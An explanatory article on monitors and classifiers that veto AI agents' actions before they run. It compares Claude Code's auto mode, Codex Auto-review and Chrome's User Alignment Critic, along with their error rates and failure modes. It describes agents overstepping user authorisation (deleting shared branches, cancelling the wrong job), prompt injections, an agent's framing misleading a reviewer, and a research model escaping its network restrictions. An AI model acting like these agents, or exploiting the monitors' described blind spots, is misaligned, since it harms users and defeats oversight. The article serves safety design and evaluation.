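# Monitors that block an AI system's actions before they are carried out

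## How an AI system's action can be stopped before it runs

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a word or part of a word. On its own it can only write text, but tools let it edit files, run commands, send email or change a database. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and reading their results. As agents take on longer jobs with less supervision, a single mistaken command can do irreversible damage. One safeguard is a monitor, a component that judges each action the model proposes and can veto it, which means stopping the action before it takes effect.

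These monitors are already in everyday use. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's programming agent now starts its interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Developers and researchers disagree about what the monitor should be. Some favour a second language model, others a text classifier trained for the job, a probe that reads the acting model's internal computations, the acting model itself, or fixed technical limits that involve no judgement. These options differ in how well they handle unfamiliar situations, how hard they are to evade, and how much delay and lost work they cause.

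### One turn of an agent's loop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user told a programming agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work on the same project. Developers keep some branches on their own machines and share others with colleagues through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match some of their names, and issued a command to delete the ones that matched. The user may have meant only the local branches.

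Developer documentation from Anthropic describes the cycle behind such an incident. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is the text given to the model. It includes the user's request, standing instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The acting model then generates its output, which may contain some reasoning in words followed by a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here the first call is for a list of the server's branches. The harness runs it and adds the result to the context. On the next turn, the model produces a second call containing the delete command, and the harness runs that too. The cycle repeats until the model produces output with no tool call, usually a short report to the user. A simple question takes two or three turns, while a complex task can take dozens of calls.

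When the model finishes writing the second call, every branch is still on the server, because the call is only text until the harness executes it. A monitor can veto the call before then. Claude Code lets developers do this through a "hook", a point where they can attach their own code. This hook runs after the model has written the tool's parameters and before the harness processes the call; a second hook runs only after the tool has finished. In one of Anthropic's examples, a script attached to the first hook checks for a particular file-deletion command and returns "deny" if it finds it. Claude Code then drops the call, and the agent continues.

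A monitor that judges an action before it runs cannot see the action's output. *ScopeJudge* (2026) formalizes this limitation for agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses and must stay within an agreed scope. Here *a*ₖ is the agent's *k*-th tool call, *o*ₖ is its output, and τ is the whole sequence of calls and outputs. A judge working afterwards can read all of τ, but a judge working before execution has only the completed steps, τ₍<ₖ₎, and the proposed call *a*ₖ, without *o*ₖ. A function φ selects and arranges what the judge reads of these, and the verdict should match a label *y*ₖ, which is 0 for a call within scope and 1 for a violation. In the branch case, the monitor cannot see the output that would show what the deletion removed, so it has to estimate the damage from the command and whatever φ passes along.

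Designers make very different choices about φ, which determines what the monitor sees. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments and the tool's description, but none of the model's reasoning. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gives its rule-based checks the agent's current plan as well. One check in *SafeHarness* (2026) reads only the tool call and a description of the task cut to 500 characters. This takes little compute, but the cut could easily remove a sentence in which the user authorised the action.

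All of these designs work only if the software running the agent can intercept every tool call and present it for inspection before execution. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) states this as an assumption. The monitor does not check effects the agent causes by other routes, or anything a long-running command does after the monitor has let it start.

### What counts as a veto

Yang's system returns one of four verdicts on each action: allow, warn, block or review. Allow and warn both let the action run, so a warning does not count as a veto here. Block stops the action, and review holds it until a person or a second policy decides.

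Monitors also differ in what happens after they block an action. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a blocked call ends the run. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer through its screen, returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same state. *GuardianAgentBench* permits a set number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. Designers also need a rule for when the monitor itself fails, since a monitor that crashes would otherwise approve everything. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* treats errors, timeouts and unreadable answers as blocks, while Yang sends such cases to review.

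Anthropic lists four causes of bad actions: an overeager agent that goes beyond what the user authorised in trying to help, an honest mistake about what a command will affect, a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads, meant to redirect it), and a model pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action is a defence against all four, so the cause matters less here than elsewhere in AI safety. However, a monitor tuned to catch one may be poor at recognising another.

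Several other safeguards can prevent or limit the same deletion and are easy to mistake for vetoes. One is refusal, which happens earlier, inside the acting model. Training has made the model likely to decline certain requests, and when it declines, it writes no tool call to intercept. Claude Code records refusals under a separate reason for stopping. This training helps least in cases like the branches, where the request is innocent and the harm comes from how far the agent took it.

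A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, regardless of the code's purpose. The deletion fails if the sandbox has no connection to the shared server, but if the agent needs that connection for its work, the sandbox has to allow it and the deletion goes through. Yang makes the same point with an agent that sends out a customer database over a connection it is allowed to use.

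Human approval happens at the same point as a monitor's check, after the AI system proposes an action and before the action runs, but a person decides whether to allow it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it edits files or runs shell commands. Users accept 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Review after the fact examines actions that have already run. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists its uses as debugging, audit and recovery. Recovery depends on whether the action is reversible. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that no such snapshot exists for changes to remote databases or other outside systems. OpenAI has used after-the-fact monitoring on its internal coding agents, reviewing each interaction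 within 30 minutes of its completion. IT Brief UK reported that faster review could eventually allow checks before actions run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer system that runs detectors on every token a model produces and passes suspicious activity to slower automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even with detection this early, a delete command takes effect long before a person reads the alert.

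An emergency halt stops a whole job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This suits an agent that is already misbehaving and may go on to do worse, and it doesn't require judging individual commands. However, it works only if the alarm leads to a shutdown, which didn't happen automatically in September 2026 when an OpenAI research model got past its network restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A veto instead holds an action until something approves it.

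Companies use these measures together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of one defence.

### When the action is text

A chatbot without tools can affect the world only through what it writes, so its "action" is the text itself. A classifier that screens an answer and withholds it before the user receives it is vetoing an action in the same sense as a monitor that stops a deletion. However, chatbots usually display their answers as they produce them, so the classifier has to screen unfinished text and may cut off an answer after the user has read the beginning. A monitor for tool calls can wait for the whole call, because a tool call does nothing until it is complete.

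Text screening came before action monitoring, and some of its tools carry over. *From Agent Traces to Trust* cites Llama Guard, a model that sorts the inputs and outputs of other models into safety categories, and argues that agents also need checks on the arguments of a tool call, the state of the system and the downstream effects. For example, nothing in the wording of the branch deletion command is offensive or dangerous, and the same command would be routine if the user had asked for it.

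### Measuring a monitor's errors

A monitor's false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Many monitors give each action a score and block it if the score is above a threshold that the developer sets.

A monitor might score three harmful actions at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it blocks actions that score above 0.65, it stops two of the harmful actions and none of the harmless ones, so its false-negative rate is one in three and its false-positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 blocks all three harmful actions but also the harmless one at 0.6, so the false-negative rate falls to zero and the false-positive rate rises to one in four. No threshold brings both rates to zero, because the harmless action at 0.6 scores higher than the harmful one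 at 0.4.

Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The seven actions form twelve pairs of one harmful and one harmless action. The harmful action scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

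A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless. If ten of 1,000 harmless actions score above every harmful action and the other 990 score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful action also blocks those ten, or 1% of the harmless actions. A developer who can tolerate blocking only 0.5% would catch no harmful actions.

Some monitors leave developers little room to adjust the threshold. The judge in *SafeHarness* must answer with one of three words, which the software converts to risk scores. A score of 0.15 lets the call proceed, 0.55 sends it to a further check, and 0.85 blocks it. Moving a cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 would change nothing, because no score falls between them. With a judge like this, developers shift the balance of errors mainly by rewording its instructions or adding another stage.

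Anthropic's published error rates for Claude Code's reviewer show the trade-off between blocking ordinary actions and missing overeager ones. A fast first check, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, and a conventional 95% confidence interval around it runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

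Error rates alone also don't show how often a block is justified, because that depends on how rare harmful actions are. If ten in every 10,000 actions were harmful, a monitor that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones would stop about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless actions, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes.

### Four meanings of "internal"

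Debates about monitors often depend on whether a monitor is internal or external to the system it checks, and "internal" can mean four things. The monitor may be part of the same product as the agent. It may run on the same weights, the learned numbers that distinguish one model from another. It may work in the same context, with access to the whole conversation. Or it may read the acting model's activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes each token.

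A monitor may share the acting model's weights, share its context or read its activations, and it can do some of these without the others. The reviewer that Anthropic describes is part of Claude Code and runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it shares weights with the acting model only when the user has chosen that same model for the work. It has a separate context, because the harness passes it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Unlike this reviewer, the detectors that OpenAI runs on every token read activations. In self-monitoring, the acting model judges its action inside the conversation that produced it. A monitor with a separate context is external, even if it is a fresh copy of the acting model with identical weights.

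The five methods differ in what they share with the acting model. A second language model usually belongs to the same product and may have the same weights, but it evaluates the action in a separate context. A trained text classifier also works from the text it is given, using weights its developers trained for screening. A probe has its own small set of weights and takes the acting model's activations as input. Self-monitoring uses the same weights and context as the model that proposed the action. Fixed limits, such as a rule against deleting anything on a shared server, can be part of the same product but share nothing else with the acting model, because they contain no model.

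## The view that a second model should judge each proposed action

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for a separate reviewer because an agent that proposes a risky command has often spent many turns on a plan that depends on it. Developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A second model that receives the action in a separate context has no task to finish and only has to decide whether the action should run. Because this decision comes from a separate model call, engineers can test and revise the approval policy without changing the agent. The argument doesn't require the reviewer to be more capable than the agent, and it would hold even if models showed no bias towards their own actions.

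A reviewer can also avoid material that the agent has to read. An agent that browses the web must read pages written by strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a reviewer that never receives those pages. It has less information than the agent, but Parker argues that its job is also simpler, since it can only approve or reject an action.

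Supporters want a language model to judge each action because a list of forbidden commands doesn't account for what the user wanted. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The command was ordinary, and a reviewer could spot the problem only by comparing it with the request, which didn't specify which job to cancel.

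The usual alternative to a reviewer model is a person clicking "approve", and Anthropic has compared the two. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected only about 5%. However, the testers were working in a test environment, and people may well be more careful with their own projects. The experiment also didn't cover commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

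### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this reviewer in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code sorts them into three tiers:

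- **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do actions the user has approved in advance with a rule.
- **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and edit files in the project's directory without review, because version control lets the user inspect those changes later.
- **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project go to the reviewer.

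Claude Code suspends some of the user's rules when auto mode starts, such as a rule that approves every Python command. That rule in effect approves anything, since a Python program can do almost whatever the user's account can do, and the reviewer would never receive the commands most able to cause damage. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written at least one rule approving shell commands, and most of those rules were about this broad.

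The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a general-purpose language model working from a long written prompt. Most of the prompt is the same for everyone, but customers can edit three slots: which code repositories and services count as trusted, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to allow. At launch, the default list had more than twenty block rules, including rules against mass deletion, disabling logs, searching stored credentials for ones that work, and deploying straight to a live service. The reviewer checks the action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. It is supposed to judge what a command would do and ignore how harmless it looks, so it should treat a chain of commands as one action and judge a script by what its contents would do.

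The rules on user intent provide most of the defence against overeager actions. They treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" authorises nothing because it is a question. The current documentation is stricter and requires a user who wants a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, to name the branch. Saying "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block. An approval normally covers one action, but a prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it, and the agent cannot lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. Whatever the user says, the reviewer should never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside party.

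The reviewer works out the user's wishes from the conversation again at every check, so if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that said "don't push", the prohibition is lost. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

Actions are also harder to judge when an agent delegates parts of its work to other agents, called subagents. The main agent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so a reviewer watching only the subagent would treat them all as authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's request is still visible. It reviews the subagent's work again at the end, because something the subagent read may have redirected it.

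In Anthropic's system, each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage, so the model reasons step by step only about the ones it flags. For those, it receives the same text with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before deciding. Because only that instruction changes, the server can reuse nearly all of its computation from the first stage.

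### Why the reviewer does not read the agent's reasoning

Before each review, Claude Code removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of its own tool calls, and the results of those calls, leaving only the user's messages and the bare commands.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. If an agent wrongly concludes that a file is its own, it will write that, and a reviewer that reads the claim may accept it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an overeager agent's explanation will usually sound reasonable. Anthropic removes the tool results to keep out prompt injections, which enter through web pages and files. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer can reject the attempt without having read the file, because the user didn't ask for it.

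Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the reviewer also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the company's collection of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the reviewer to less of the agent's framing. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. These results support the chosen design, but not very firmly, because the collection of overeager actions is small. Anthropic also reports only the combined effect of adding the messages and tool results, so it isn't clear which of them made the reviewer worse.

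The drawback is that the reviewer cannot determine where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found the name through a proper search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for better protection against prompt injection.

In an experiment by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, hiding tool results from the reviewing model mattered little when the user's request was vague and considerably more when it was precise. Nine models judged the same 227 actions, proposed by three programming agents, with and without the tool results. Under the users' original requests, the reviewers missed 58% of unauthorised actions without the results and 62% with them. The researchers then added a sentence to each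 request saying exactly which objects the agent was allowed to change, and misses fell to 9% without the results and 2% with them. The results helped most with commands that cancel jobs, because the command contains only an identifier and the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. For these commands, adding the results cut misses from 60% to 4%.

Anthropic has since moved partway towards giving the reviewer more information. The reviewer now also receives the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, then passes the results to the reviewer. These facts come from the software around the agent, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. After changes of this kind, the reviewer's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks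 by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

A developer can hide the reasoning from this reviewer and still have another monitor read it. Reviewing actions can catch a rule violation even when the model conceals its motive, while reading the reasoning may reveal a bad motive behind actions that look harmless. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

### Auto mode's error rates

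At launch, adding the slower check cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised missed overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic also tested both stages on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The slower check runs only on flagged actions and can only release them or leave them blocked, so adding it could only have reduced false alarms and increased misses. The fast check flagged roughly 850 harmless calls among 10,000, and the slower check released about 810 of them, or 95%. Among the actions that the fast check had correctly flagged, it released about 11% of the overeager ones and about 4% of the synthetic leaks. The slower check is therefore much better than chance at telling false alarms from real ones, but a developer who cares more about safety than convenience could reasonably leave it out.

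The interval of roughly 9% to 30% around the 17% follows from the Wilson method, a standard calculation for proportions. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, it gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

This comes to 19.6% plus or minus 10.2 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from one miss in eleven to nearly one in three. The rise from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six actions. The 6.6% would also mean 3.4 actions out of 52. Anthropic doesn't explain this fraction, though an average over repeated runs would produce one like it. The rate for synthetic leaks is more precise, between about 4% and 7%, but it was measured on generated commands, many deliberately obscured, rather than on the mistakes of a helpful agent.

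In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the force-push or deletion but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent to the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every rewording it tried did more harm than good. The later requirement that users name the branch appears to target the same weakness.

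Anthropic has not published a new figure for real overeager actions since March, and the reviewer has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5. In its August announcement, the company instead compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded each session for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The difference is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

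Independent tests have produced much higher miss rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. The agent made 253 changes, and 81% of those that went beyond the permitted targets took effect. One reason was that auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all the changes. Among the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose. Real work presumably contains fewer ambiguous cases, but the branch deletion shows that they do occur.

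In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much auto mode would allow if an agent proposed tool calls that its task didn't need. They generated such calls for 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action affecting money or other people. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total. Four other defences allowed between 8% and 13%, and a simple list of the tools each task needs, with no check on how the agent uses them, would have allowed 36%.

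Auto mode reduced the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points. Permission Assistant, one of the stricter defences, is also a language model that reads the user's request and the proposed call. With the same underlying model as auto mode, it allowed 8% and reduced task completion by 11.3 points. Reviewers that are language models can therefore differ in strictness, and much of that depends on the policy in the prompt. Anthropic wrote auto mode's default rules for software work, which may explain why so many unneeded banking and travel actions got through.

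The researchers also found that auto mode relies heavily on the user's words. When they put the instruction for a test call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, so they had to put it in the agent's background instructions instead. Anthropic designed auto mode to behave this way for most actions, but as a result the reviewer offers little protection against a user's own bad instructions.

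### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for its programming agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit an assigned folder and run local commands, but has no network access by default. Auto-review keeps those limits and changes only who approves or denies the agent's requests to go beyond them.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an agent that works inside a sandbox until it needs something outside, such as a network connection, a file in another folder or a website it hasn't visited. The agent then requests approval, and Codex sends the request to a reviewer, which is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer returns a decision with its reasons. If the reviewer approves the action, it runs. Otherwise, the agent has to look for a safer way or ask the user.

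Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, and only three of the denials ended with a question to the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible progress updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does. Neither company's reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning, but Anthropic also withholds the agent's public statements and the text the agent has read. The extra evidence lets OpenAI's reviewer check where a job's name came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's framing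 and to any prompt injection in the tool results.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved in real internal work, and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. In the first test, the user's decision counted as correct. But Trębacz and colleagues cite careless approval as one reason for building Auto-review, so some of those approvals were probably mistakes, and a reviewer that repeated them would still score well. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind the 90.3%, so outsiders can't calculate its margin of error.

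The policy aims to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, not everything the user didn't authorise. In prompt injection tests, the reviewer denied 99.3% of cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering with data. According to OpenAI, it allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and the company's researchers often agreed.

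The design also leaves everything inside the sandbox unreviewed. OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it isn't meant to catch a model that hides its intentions. In May 2026, OpenAI still sent approval requests to the user by default, so Auto-review protected only people who had turned it on. Two months later, the company investigated reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said the model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. The deletions happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer, without the sandbox or Auto-review.

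### The User Alignment Critic in Chrome

Google's reviewer works in a web browser, where nearly everything the agent reads comes from strangers. A planning model reads the page and chooses the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. A separate model built with Gemini, called the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the step serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. A variant of the critic also checks sites before the agent first opens them during a task.

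The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and none of the unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. Google drew part of the idea from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system. Parker doesn't list what the metadata includes, and the errors the critic can catch depend largely on that. If the metadata shows that the agent is about to click "buy" on a clothing site, the critic can compare that with a request for a T-shirt. It presumably couldn't detect that the agent had misread the page and chosen the wrong size. Chrome's agent is also supposed to check with the user before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, which covers some of this risk.

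Google's two main accounts of the critic include no error rates. Parker mentions automated tests that measure how often attacks succeed, but gives no results. Eight months later, Berschadski (2026) describes the same metadata-only design in *Future Mode Part 2* and writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but also gives no figures. The argument for isolating the reviewer is good, but there is no public evidence of how many harmful actions the critic misses or how many harmless ones it blocks.

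### Comparing the three

The companies agree that the reviewer should not read the agent's private reasoning. They disagree about most of the rest.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests, external tools, file changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox | Each action the planner proposes |
| User's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
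| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes | No |
| Tool results or page content | No | Yes, shortened | No |
| Checks of its own | No, but Claude Code supplies some facts | Read-only, rarely used | None described |

OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% are not good evidence that Auto-review catches more overeager actions, because OpenAI's cases are synthetic and Anthropic's are real. The kind of test matters a great deal. The same Anthropic reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions but 5.7% of synthetic leaks. The rates for harmless actions aren't comparable either. Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, all of which had already reached the edge of a sandbox. Its denials come to 0.07% of everything Codex did. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from a different mix of work, with different rules about what needs review.

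Testing two products on the same scenarios can still give a misleading comparison of their reviewers, because the acting models also differ. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run Codex with Auto-review and Claude Code in auto mode on the same prompt-injection scenarios. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex and never against Claude Code. With no reviewer, the rates were 19.03% for OpenAI's model and an average of 0.09% for Anthropic's, so most of the gap came from the acting models.

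Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on Ji and colleagues' tasks, using newer models. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. These rates are hard to compare because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and Codex's agent proposed far more unauthorised ones. The verdicts also vary between runs. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer, it approved 10 in one run and 16 in another. None of the three reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones, which is more worrying for the whole approach.

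The researchers trace this mainly to missing information. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. A typical request asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Anthropic's rules would in principle cover such cases, since they treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. But a reviewer that applied them strictly would have to block the correct deletions too, and Claude Code's reviewer was already blocking 37% of authorised actions.

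A stronger reviewer didn't help here, although OpenAI reports that more powerful models do better in its own tests. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of the 84 actions for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

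Adding a sentence to each request that said which objects the agent could change worked much better. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%, and Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%. All three also blocked fewer authorised actions. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which users' instructions often aren't. When the agents repeated the tasks with the same sentences, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. A second model that knows no more than the agent about what the user wants will tend to miss the same mistakes, even though it has its own context.

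Some of the remaining misses came from the reviewer's policy. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the rules stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. These approvals are consistent with OpenAI's aim of stopping serious harm, but a user who had said which files were off limits would probably count them as failures.

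## The view that trained classifiers should screen everything the model reads and writes

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose models that follow written instructions. A developer can instead train a classifier, a model built for one screening job, and run it on every prompt and answer. Anthropic did this to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attackers try to get such help with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid. In this domain the developer can specify in advance what is forbidden, whoever is asking, so the classifier doesn't have to judge what a particular user authorised. The reviewers of agent actions made most of their mistakes in judging that.

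### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the content to permit and the content to forbid. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list of permitted content keeps the classifier from learning to block anything that mentions chemistry.

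A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers translate and rephrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model generate new attacks. They also add harmless material from other sources so the classifier learns what to let through. Finally, they fine-tune existing language models on the collection, which means training them further on this one task.

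The first version had two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read the answer as the model produced it. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

Training the second classifier was awkward because each example had one label, *y*, for the whole answer, while the classifier had to make a prediction at every token. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

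λ·*L*(next token) + Σ *L*(*y*, *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens and the sum runs over all positions. The first term keeps the model good at predicting text, and the second penalises every estimate that disagrees with the final label. At first, *p*ₜ was simply the classifier's score at that token. Over the first three quarters of training, the researchers gradually replaced it with the highest score so far, because a system that has stopped an answer cannot take the decision back. If the scores run 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer ends at the third token, and the low fourth score makes no difference.

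Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to do the same job with no examples, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of the three, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run. This is direct evidence that training works better than prompting, at least on this subject. The team generated the test attacks itself, but included kinds of attack missing from the training data.

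### What the first version cost

The prototype's thresholds were so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also reset the thresholds, searching for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on public collections of harmless prompts under fixed limits.

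The improved version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic reports that this increase was not statistically significant. However, the 0.38 figure comes from a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The extra refusals were also more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average understates the inconvenience to chemists.

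### Judging the answer together with the prompt

In the first version, one classifier read the prompt alone and another read the answer alone, so neither could reliably catch harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt first. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. The server keeps its computation on the earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess that text for each batch.

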